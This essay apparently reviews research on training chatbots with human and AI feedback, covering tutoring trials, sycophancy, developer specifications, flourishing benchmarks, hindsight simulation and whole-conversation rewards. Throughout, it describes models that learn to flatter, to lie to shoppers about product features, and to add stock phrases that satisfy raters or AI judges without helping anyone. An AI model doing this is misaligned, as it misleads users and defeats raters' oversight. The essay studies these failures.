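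The students misjudged how much the chatbots had helped them. In surveys, those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. If a developer had asked the students to rate their practice sessions, they would probably have rated both chatbots above the textbook. Practice grades were still higher for the better of the two chatbots, so an immediate measure can be useful for choosing between designs even when it greatly exaggerates what both achieve.

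Other experiments show that AI help can teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked through mathematics problems, some with help that ChatGPT had written in advance. Scores rose by 17% for people who had ChatGPT's help and by 1.85% for people who had no help. The gain with ChatGPT's help was at least as large as with help written by human tutors. The control group had nothing to consult when stuck, whereas the Turkish students had textbooks and notes. The people who had ChatGPT's help received prepared material instead of a chatbot that would do whatever they asked.

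### Programmers who could tell, at least after a quiz

Adults who are paid for their work have more reason than schoolchildren to let an AI do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half could use an AI assistant running on GPT‑4o, which could produce complete and correct code for both tasks. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

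The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27 (d = 0.74), and were not significantly faster. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, so they had practised this skill.

Unlike the Turkish students, these programmers seem to have noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale, the group without AI reported learning more, while both groups reported enjoying the task a great deal. A rating based on enjoyment would have shown little of the loss, but a direct question about learning revealed it. The programmers answered that question after the quiz, though, and the quiz may have shown them how little they knew. They were also experienced; more than half had written code for at least seven years.

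Most of the early-career developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, searching and trial and error. They kept using AI because it was faster. A programmer who knowingly accepts shallower learning for speed may rate a complete answer highly without overestimating how much it taught her.

In recordings of the Trio experiment, four people had the assistant write all the code, pasted it in and moved on. They averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked follow-up questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the people who asked questions may have been keener to learn in the first place. Even so, a rater comparing the responses that contained the code could not have known which programmers would learn from them.

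### Giving up sooner

Always having an answer available might affect people's willingness to try as well as their ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied both in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants in the AI groups worked on a series of problems with GPT‑5 in a sidebar. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers had given GPT‑5 the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for wrong answers.

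| Last three problems | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken before practice. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The differences on both measures were clear for reading comprehension.

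In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. These groups had done about equally well before practice, which makes it less likely that the people who asked for answers were simply worse at fractions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

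Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing problems solved in seconds, they may find ordinary effort unusually slow. They also miss the chance to discover what they can do alone, so they may expect to fail. A less worrying explanation is that people who had just lost a convenient tool saw no point in working through fractions for a fixed payment. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months of use.

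Another experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), varied the price participants paid to ask an AI for help with logic puzzles. Scores later rose by 1.95 points for people without AI, 1.66 for those who paid a high price and 1.32 for those who paid a low one. This order is consistent with easy help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the no-AI and low-price groups missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

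Like the trials of AI advice and companionship, these experiments did not compare training methods, so they cannot show how much of the loss in learning comes from training on approval. But if learners cannot tell that they are learning less, they will not use their ratings to discourage the kind of help that causes it.

### Training a tutor on something other than approval

GPT Tutor was the same model as GPT Base with different instructions. A developer can go further and change the reward used in training. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on choices between possible tutor replies. One model predicted how likely a student was to answer correctly after each reply, and another graded the reply against a list of good teaching practices. The trained tutor's replies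 raised the predicted chance of a correct answer, and their teaching quality was about the same as that of replies from GPT‑4o, a much larger model.

The second criterion matters because the easiest way to get a correct answer from a student is to give most of it away. But the student's next answer is also an early measure, available within a minute, and the example of the calculus professors shows how far early results can differ from later ones. The outcome was also a prediction, so the experiment does not establish that real students learned more.

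Google has used teachers' judgments in developing LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model meant for teaching. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google researchers and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors checked each one before sending it, approving about three quarters with almost no changes. Pupils who had received this help then solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had chatted with a human tutor alone. Success on later problems is closer to a real learning outcome than teachers' judgments are, although the trial was small and human supervision was part of the treatment.

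Neither project compared a tutor trained on teaching quality with one trained on pupils' ratings, so their results don't show how much approval a developer would have to give up. The loss could be small where teachers can require a particular tool, but a student working at home can switch from a tutor that offers hints to a chatbot that gives her the answer. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect tutors that teach by asking questions to be no more than a "band-aid", although their own results for people who asked for hints suggest that such tutors are worth testing.

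### From skill to character

The experiments on learning seem relevant to patience, honesty and good judgment because character, like skill, depends on practice. A chatbot that writes an apology for the woman who quarrelled with her sister resembles GPT Base, while one that asks her what she regrets and lets her find the words resembles GPT Tutor. She may well prefer the finished apology, for much the same reason physics students preferred the polished lecture. On this analogy, her struggle to write a clumsy apology herself is a desirable difficulty.

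The evidence on persistence is the most relevant to character, since a person can be able to solve a problem and still not try. Besides the skipping rates, there is some evidence that AI can strengthen habits like persistence. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for socioeconomically disadvantaged students that forbade the AI to supply answers and had it ask about strategy and reflection instead. It concludes that AI used in this way can support students' ability to manage their own learning. But that ability is very different from patience with a difficult relative, and skipping three fraction problems in an online experiment is weak evidence of whether someone gives up on a friendship.

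The analogy weakens further because there is no agreed test of character. An exam measures what a student can do when she is trying, so it works even though she knows she is taking it. A test of patience would have to measure what the woman does when she is tired, her sister is being unfair and she doesn't think anyone is assessing her. If she knew she was being tested, she could behave patiently for an hour.

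Such a test would also be hard to mark. Everyone agrees that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2, but people who know both sisters might disagree about whether she should have phoned again or left her sister alone for a month. More persistence is not always better, because good judgment includes knowing when to stop. If an experimenter counted apologies or minutes spent trying, a model could learn to raise that proxy without improving anyone's judgment.

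A failed exam can also show a student that she learned less than she thought, as the quiz may have done for the programmers. A loss of patience can be harder to notice, because the person losing it may believe instead that other people have become more tiresome. The woman might even see her sister's silence as confirmation that the chatbot was right about her. Her friends might notice the change before she did, and their opinion would be evidence of it, though it wouldn't measure the change as an exam score would.

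So the teaching experiments give a reason to suspect that people undervalue help that makes them do hard things themselves. They do not show that chatbots weaken character, or that not writing the apology for someone would improve it. Someone in distress may be unable to write anything until she has calmed down, and making her struggle before then would be as useless as giving a student a problem far beyond their level.

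### Skills that people no longer need

A lower score on a test without AI matters only if the person will need to do the task without AI or needs the skill for something else. Programmers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) read documentation less often when they use AI, and learn fewer programming languages or learn them more superficially. The study describes them as instead getting better at designing software and directing AI systems. It also finds that they do less of the work of breaking a problem into parts, but does not settle whether that skill still matters when an AI writes the code.

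Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgment when they designed their quiz. They left out questions that required writing code, partly because they expect details of syntax to matter less in future, and kept questions on concepts, reading code and finding errors, which people need to check an AI's work. This makes their result harder to dismiss than a decline in remembering commands would be, at least while people have to supervise the code. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that although an adult can leave fractions to a calculator, a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra.

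The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. An expert who hands over part of her work has some idea of what she is giving up and can often relearn it, whereas a novice has to decide whether a skill is worth the effort before she knows what it would let her do. Other people may also lose out. Denton and colleagues cite researchers who speculate that people who get their answers from AI will contribute less to the shared knowledge that others learn from, a loss that no individual learner would notice in her own results.

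## Can raters and AI judges be told to weigh the long term?

Most people in the studies of advice, companionship and teaching judged a chatbot or a lesson by how much they liked it or how much it seemed to have taught them. A defender of immediate feedback can reply that they were asked the wrong question. Paid raters follow instructions and an AI judge follows written principles, so a developer could ask both which response will serve the user best in the long run, and still collect judgments of single responses.

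This reply is stronger than it may look, because a judge can take a delayed effect into account without observing it. For example, anyone can mark down a response that recommends cigarettes for stress, because epidemiologists have already shown that smoking causes cancer. Some of the evidence on learning also supports the reply. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers with and without AI enjoyed the task equally, but their answers differed when asked how much they had learned. GPT Tutor's hints, which teachers helped design, largely prevented the harm that the plain chatbot did to exam results.

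### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents describing how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Anthropic's model to give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to immediate interests. They also want it to respect the user's right to make decisions about her own life and to avoid paternalism.

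Askell and colleagues accept a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and then Claude should simply supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend does them good, not because they feel compelled.

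Endorsement on reflection differs from retrospective endorsement because the reflection hasn't happened when Claude responds. A judge applying the reflection test to the message for the woman's sister has to guess what the woman would think of it if she considered it carefully. The guess is harder if months of conversation have changed the beliefs she would reflect with.

OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and describes its purpose in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Its defaults include avoiding sycophancy, and in it OpenAI commits to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In October 2025 OpenAI made explicit that its models should support and respect users' relationships with other people.

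The two companies give these aims different roles. Askell and colleagues want Claude's helpfulness to come from care for the user's overall flourishing. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, and wants its models to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users rather than pursue that goal independently. OpenAI says it writes specific policies partly because a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what she will do with a response, which is also true of a rater.

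OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) is closer to a statement about measurement. The company writes that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, it changed how it uses feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also writes that if someone asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the question through rather than answer it for her.

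OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits do at least come later than a thumbs-up. But the woman who comes back every Sunday for help with another message to her sister would count as a success whether the two were making peace or drifting apart.

### How a principle reaches the model

A document can affect training in several ways, only some of which involve a rater. Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude uses it to write synthetic training data, including material that helps Claude learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses.

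The rankings are immediate feedback from an AI rater given much fuller instructions than the 16 short principles of 2022. The responses are examples to imitate, and they may matter at least as much as the rankings, since imitation accounted for most of the sycophancy in the small models that Yang and colleagues studied. Anthropic has not published how much of Claude's training consists of each.

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves the details of training out of it. It has published more about one area, conversations in which users may be in distress or too attached to ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, to the features of such conversations and to good and bad responses. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported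 the research over several months. Some wrote ideal responses, and some rated the safety of responses from different models. OpenAI had earlier worked with over 90 physicians to write rubrics for judging multi-turn conversations.

These clinicians are raters too, but they know much more than a typical annotator about what later happens to people in distress. Their experience is the best available substitute for waiting to see outcomes, as epidemiologists do. But that experience comes from patients, and how well it applies to people who talk to a chatbot every night is an open question. OpenAI does not publish how much weight their ratings have in training.

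### Do models follow the principles?

OpenAI tested GPT‑5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in which users showed signs of emotional reliance, such as preferring ChatGPT to people. An automated grader checked the model's responses against the taxonomy. OpenAI reports that the August 2025 version complied in 50.7% of cases and the October version in 97.6%. It estimates that the update cut the rate of non-compliant responses in ordinary use by about 80%.

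In a set of 507 responses, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT‑4o, whereas the failure rate on the automated test fell by about 95%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because each compares the new model with a different older one. One reason to trust the clinicians' figure more is that OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automated test mainly measured how well the model had learned them. The clinicians could also object to things the taxonomies had left out.

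The result also depends on which cases a developer tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT‑5 showed "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, yet the August version failed half of the difficult cases on the later test. Both can be true, because OpenAI chose cases that were likely to draw bad responses.

OpenAI released test scenarios for the Model Spec as a whole in March 2026 and reports that its newer models comply better than its older ones, though it acknowledges that a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent policies. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, concludes that significant gaps remain and cites the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o as an example. Sycophancy also remained common in the conversations about relationships that Anthropic analysed in 2026, and Sharma and colleagues found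 that the Anthropic reward model they tested did little to discourage disempowering responses.

So a developer can make a specific fault much rarer by describing it, training against it and testing for it. But all these results concern what models write. In OpenAI's sample response, ChatGPT kindly tells a user who prefers talking to AI over real people that it is there to add to the good things people give her, not replace them, and that she deserves connection with others too. It ends by asking what makes their conversations feel easier. OpenAI does not report whether users who received such responses saw more of their friends.

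### Advice to talk to a friend

If a developer wants raters to weigh a long-term benefit, the instructions have to refer to something raters can find in a response. Raters cannot check whether a user will be less isolated next year, but they can check whether the response encourages her to talk to someone. Rewarding that encouragement helps only to the extent that encouraging responses reduce isolation more than other responses do.

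The example of the woman who quarrelled with her sister shows how far the two can differ. The three original replies have the same invented numbers as before: flattery, which calls her sister selfish (r = 1, V = −1), kind candour (r = 0.8, V = 1) and bluntness (r = 0, V = 1). Kind candour now also suggests phoning the sister, and a fourth reply repeats the flattery but adds that it might help to talk to a friend. Raters like this flattery with advice almost as much as plain flattery (r = 0.95), and it does the same harm (V = −1).

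Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of the four responses before training, and the optimization pressure is λ = 10. One developer adds 1 to the score of every response that encourages contact with other people. Another subtracts 1 from the score of every response that condemns someone who isn't there to answer.

| Training | Responses that encourage contact | Kind candour | Expected V |
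|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 0.00 |
| Raters' preferences only | 43% | 8% | −0.84 |
| Plus 1 for encouraging contact | over 99.9% | 18% | −0.64 |
| Minus 1 for condemning the absent | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

Under either rule, nearly every response encourages contact, so a test that counted encouragements would give both models full marks. But the model trained with the bonus mostly writes flattery with a line of advice at the end, while the one trained with the penalty writes kind candour. The bonus raises V only a little because the model can earn it by adding a sentence to the response that raters already preferred. The penalty works much better because this kind of flattery consists in condemning the sister, so the model can't avoid the penalty without giving up the flattery.

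A good instruction for raters therefore names a feature that a response can hardly include, or avoid, without doing the intended good. Such features are hard to find. The penalty would also apply to a response that correctly told the woman that her sister had been taking money from their mother. Under enough pressure, a model might also learn to hint at claims it would be penalized for stating.

The model then adds the line about talking to a friend to a certain kind of conversation, whether or not it suits the person. After twenty Sundays the woman will have read it twenty times and will probably skip it. It might be useless even the first time, if the friend she would talk to already agrees with everything she says about her sister.

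Such phrases can also mislead AI judges, as "but you know best" sometimes misled Sharma and colleagues' AI grader. A model trained on those grades could have learned to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Both companies recognise the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. Askell and colleagues discuss a rule much like the one in the example, "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They fear that a model trained to follow it even when it isn't in the person's interest would come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself from blame than about the person's needs, and would carry this attitude into other conversations.

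This is one of Anthropic's reasons for preferring good judgment to strict rules, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify. If the developer tells raters to look for a sentence that recommends a friend or a therapist, they will agree with one another, but the model may learn little more than to include that sentence. The developer could instead tell them to reward real care for the user's flourishing. A stock phrase is then less likely to satisfy them, but each rater has to predict how the response will affect the user.

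### Scoring responses for flourishing

Some benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, now score responses for their contribution to a good life. The technology company Gloo published the Flourishing AI Benchmark in 2025. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions, including character, close relationships, meaning and faith. AI judges grade the answers that are matters of opinion. The overall score is a geometric mean, so high scores on some dimensions cannot make up for a very low score on another.

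HumaneBench, which the organisation Building Humane Technology released later that year, gives models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. AI models judge the responses, and people first scored some by hand to check these AI judges. The tested models scored higher when instructed to put the user's well-being first, and most behaved harmfully when instructed to disregard it.

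The HumaneBench result supports part of the defender's reply. Models have learned enough about what a caring response looks like to produce one when given a sentence of instruction. But both benchmarks grade a model's responses to prepared prompts, and neither measures what happened to users afterwards. Checking HumaneBench's AI judges against people shows that both recognise the same signs of a caring response. Testing whether those signs predict how users fare would require randomly assigning people to high-scoring or low-scoring models and comparing how they were doing months later.

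The risk grows when a developer trains a model on such a benchmark instead of only testing with it. A high score is weak evidence of good effects even without that training, and it is weaker evidence if the model has learned what the judges reward.

### How well can anyone forecast the effects?

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71–77% of cases, which gives some idea of how reliable expert judgment is. If two clinicians are each right with probability a and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71–77% then implies that each is right about 82–87% of the time.

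That would be a respectable standard, but it relies heavily on the assumption that experts make mistakes independently. Clinicians with similar training may share a belief about what helps people in the long run, and if that belief is wrong, they will all make the same mistake. Their agreement shows that they are looking for the same thing in a response, but a follow-up is needed to show whether they are right about its effects.

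Follow-ups so far suggest that the effects of a conversational style are hard to foresee. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots made no measurable difference to emotional health, but a judge told to protect users' mental health might have marked them down for encouraging attachment or up for comforting lonely people. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, flattery made people slightly less satisfied with their friends' company, but it didn't keep them away from their friends, as a judge might have expected it to. Effects this small are hard to detect even in a trial with over a thousand participants, so it isn't surprising if a person can't predict them from a single response.

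Teaching offers better prospects, because cognitive psychologists have spent decades measuring what people retain. A teacher who prefers a hint to a full solution is applying that research. But the British trial of LearnLM did not test whether the drafts that tutors approved taught more than those they rejected, so it does not show how well tutors can predict what helps students learn.

Anderson and colleagues propose something similar for personal advice. Judges would score each response for features that psychology links to well-being, such as whether it helps the user live with an ambiguous situation instead of settling it too early, invites her to take another person's perspective, and keeps emotional support separate from endorsement of what she thinks or plans. These are better features to score than a recommendation to see a friend, because a model cannot easily satisfy them by adding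 one sentence. In Anderson and colleagues' example of the ambiguous romantic interest, the answer that the other person is probably just busy would score badly the first time the model gave it, so judges could catch the problem before weeks of repetition did harm.

Anderson and colleagues stress that such markers still need to be checked against outcomes that matter, and the evidence for them is indirect. For perspective-taking, they cite a review of how flexibility in taking perspectives relates to emotional well-being, but a chatbot that invites a person to take another's view may not make her better at it. Experiments on conflicts also disagree about how much harm chatbots do. Users of Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot became less willing to make peace, while Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of perspective-taking.

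A judge can therefore forecast better when there is more research to draw on. Denton and colleagues observe that evidence about the long-term effects of AI generally appears after a model has been developed, and rarely influences the objectives, training data or evaluations that shape the next one. They add that such effects are hard to trace to a particular model behaviour, because so much else happens in people's lives. Ibrahim and colleagues' results on GPT‑4o appeared in 2026, after OpenAI had made GPT‑5 the default in ChatGPT. But they varied the chatbot's style while keeping the model the same, so their finding concerns unearned agreement, which judges can look for in any later model's responses.

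## Can simulated consequences stand in for the wait?

Raters have to imagine the consequences of a response, and they rarely find out whether they were right. Liang and colleagues propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which a model simulates these consequences and the rater sees them before judging the response. This replaces weeks or months of waiting with a few days of computing, and no real person has to live with the results of bad advice while the chatbot learns.

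### Judging after the outcome

In this method, the user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, such as which television to buy. A second model, the simulator, then generates the outcome of that decision, for example that the television lacks a feature the user needed. The rater judges the conversation only after seeing this outcome. The rater's choices train the chatbot as they would in RLHF, with or without a separate reward model.

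A rater who judges immediately reports the foresight value, which depends on b(s), her beliefs after reading the response. The hindsight value uses the simulator's beliefs instead. In the same simplified form,

hindsight value = sum over situations s of w(s) × U(s)

where w(s) is the probability that the simulator gives to situation s without having read the response. As before, U(s) is the benefit to expect in that situation, given how the user will act. No amount of exaggeration can change w(s), so a response can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

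Suppose a shopper needs 8K resolution and the only television available doesn't have it. A purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot falsely tells her that it does, and she is 95% sure it does when she buys. The purchase is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 by her own forecast. A simulator without access to the chatbot's claim might assign a 10% chance that the television has 8K, which makes the purchase worth 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. An honest answer would have led her to buy nothing, which is worth 0, so honesty scores higher when the simulator's estimate is used.

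The simulator's error in this example does no harm. The true chance is zero, but even if the simulator put it at 40%, the honest answer would score higher. Liang and colleagues stress that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

This protection doesn't cover the simulator's own errors. If the simulator put the chance at 60%, buying would be worth 0.20, and training would reward any response that persuaded the shopper to buy, including the lie. A chatbot trained this way can't get a higher reward by inflating the rater's expectations, but it can still learn to steer people toward actions that the simulator overrates.

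### A shop with the answers in a table

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in an invented online shop. A customer chooses among three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. A table lists a price and eight features for each product, and leaves some features unspecified. The chatbot can see the table, but the customer has to ask. She has one absolute requirement, and in some versions she also wants the lowest price. Her utility, U, is

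- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that fails her requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, if she buys a suitable one.

If two televisions meet her requirement, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small, freely available models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the simulator and the rater. It compared conversations in two shops and chose the one with the better service. The training data for each task consisted of 10,000 of these choices.

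With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while their utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When the rater judged | Simulator | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| In hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| In hindsight | The chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

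Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement, and they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. The last row supports the claim that a simulator need not be perfect, since the small model predicted outcomes less accurately and still brought utility above zero. In training on restaurant recommendations and online courses, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight gave better utility.

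The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, chose questions from a short menu, and read answers that the chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and could keep it or return it. Everyone rated the service again.

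| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users initially rated the two chatbots about the same, so an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before its sycophantic update would have given a developer no reason to choose the better one. Encouragingly, the similar ratings also suggest that a chatbot can be honest without losing much approval. Users who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher initial ratings also tended to have higher utility, but there was no significant relationship among users of the other chatbot. Immediate feedback is therefore more informative when an assistant is truthful, because a user's forecast depends on the information she has.

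The training also affected behaviour outside the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback. On HaluEval, a model has to recognise whether a response contains made-up information, so guessing gets about half the cases right. For answers to questions, the original model scored 57%, the model trained on immediate feedback 50% and the hindsight-trained one 58%. Most of the advantage of hindsight feedback on this test therefore came from avoiding the damage that immediate feedback did. Training on one narrow task can evidently make a small model more or less truthful in general, though these benchmarks don't measure whether anyone is better off later.

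All the raters in training were AI models. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the AI rater agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a rater with a true agreement rate of 75% would match the majority on all ten about once in 18 attempts. The AI customer's decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Both tasks were simple, because the customer had one stated requirement and each product either met it or didn't.

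### From a television to a sister

The shopping task covers the simplest way a rater can miss something of value, because the relevant fact already exists and one check will reveal it. A television either has 8K resolution or lacks it on the day the customer buys it, even if she only finds out later. Everyone also agrees on how to score the outcome, and a real shop could compare its simulator with thousands of returned products and correct it within weeks.

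Even in the shop, the rater may see too little in hindsight. In one example, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. The hindsight-trained chatbot tells her that only the $950 model has adjustable racks, although the $770 model has them too. She buys the more expensive machine, which scores 0.81. If the rater learns only that the racks are adjustable, the purchase looks like a complete success. To notice the loss, the rater would need to know what would have happened if the customer had bought something else.

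A simulator of the quarrel between the sisters would lack most of these advantages. It would have to predict the sister's reaction from the woman's account, which may be one-sided. The shop simulator can ignore the chatbot's words and consider only the product, but this one would have to read the chatbot's message, because the woman sends it to her sister. A message that seems moving to a language model may move the simulated sister much more than the real one. Training would then favour such messages, and the argument that the chatbot cannot influence the simulator would no longer apply.

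A simulation may also cover too little time. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater's preferences come closer to the ideal ones as she sees further ahead. Suppose each day's benefit counts γ times as much as the previous day's, where γ is slightly below 1. If she sees n days, the days she doesn't see can still account for up to γⁿ of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.999, a benefit a year away counts for 69% as much as one today, and up to 97% of the possible difference can lie beyond the first thirty days. One day may be enough to judge a television. The proof also assumes that what the rater sees is accurate, and a simulator of family life has more chances to make mistakes with each day it adds.

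A change of character is even harder to simulate, because it comes from practice. A language model that plays the woman after twenty Sundays produces what its training text suggests such a woman would say, without having spent those Sundays writing apologies or avoiding them. If that text portrays struggling with an apology as making people patient, the simulated woman will become patient, whether or not real people do. The rater sees a forecast written as a story. The forecast may be good, but the story adds no evidence about what happens to people, and its detail may make the rater overconfident.

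Long simulations are much more trustworthy when people have written down the rules of the simulated world. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a simulated business in which an AI agent's decisions have effects over dozens of days. The researchers can restore any morning between day 60 and day 85 and run four different continuations from it with the same history and the same future luck, so any difference in profit comes from the agent's decisions. Real events, such as a Sunday with the woman's sister, can't be replayed this way.

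*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, falls between the business and the quarrel. It follows a simulated investor's changing state of mind and later trades while a market responds. The profit or loss on a given trade can be calculated, but whether a real investor would panic and sell after the same advice depends on how people behave.

### Rewards for a whole conversation

Developers can also extend the horizon by scoring whole conversations. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method and argues that rewarding each response separately encourages a model to answer straight away, even when asking a question first would save the user trouble later.

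In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not want. Another response first asks what the user needs. An AI judge of helpfulness prefers the finished code. When the researchers simulate the next few turns, however, the question scores much higher because it leads to code that works as intended.

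To score a response, the method simulates several continuations of the conversation and averages their rewards. Each continuation receives

reward = task success − min(k × tokens, 1) + interactivity

where tokens are the fragments of words that the user has to read and write, and k sets how heavily length counts. Interactivity is an AI judge's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and has a goal that the assistant cannot see. The simulation looks at most one, two or three turns ahead. On a document-editing task, all three versions did better overall than training on immediate rewards, and Wu and colleagues consider two turns the best compromise between benefit and cost.

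They trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way on editing, coding and mathematics. Averaged over the three, the trained model did 18.5% better on the tasks and scored 46.3% higher for interactivity than the same model instructed to ask questions. These are relative gains from a low base. In mathematics, for instance, the share of correct solutions rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

The method also helped real people. In a study with 201 participants, who each wrote a document over at least eight turns, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while ratings of the trained one rose. One person complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the trained model asked too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions,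 up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

Even a longer conversation covers only a short part of a person's life. The sessions in this study lasted 28 minutes on average. In half an hour, such an assistant might ask the woman good questions about her sister and help her write a message that said what she meant, but her sister's reply would still come later, outside the horizon.

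Rewarding the whole conversation can make some long-term outcomes worse, such as how much a student learns. In the mathematics task, a conversation succeeds if it ends with a correct solution, whether the user or the model worked it out, and the length penalty favours getting there quickly. Training a tutor on that reward would encourage it to behave like GPT Base, the chatbot that helped Turkish students through their practice problems and left them worse prepared for the exam. For students, the method needs a different measure of success, such as whether they can solve the next problem alone.

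The interactivity score raises a similar question for companionship, since an engaging conversation may not help a lonely person. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study talked about their conflicts for eight rounds, and the sycophantic chatbot left them more convinced that they were in the right. A reward based on their satisfaction at the end of those rounds would have favoured that chatbot.

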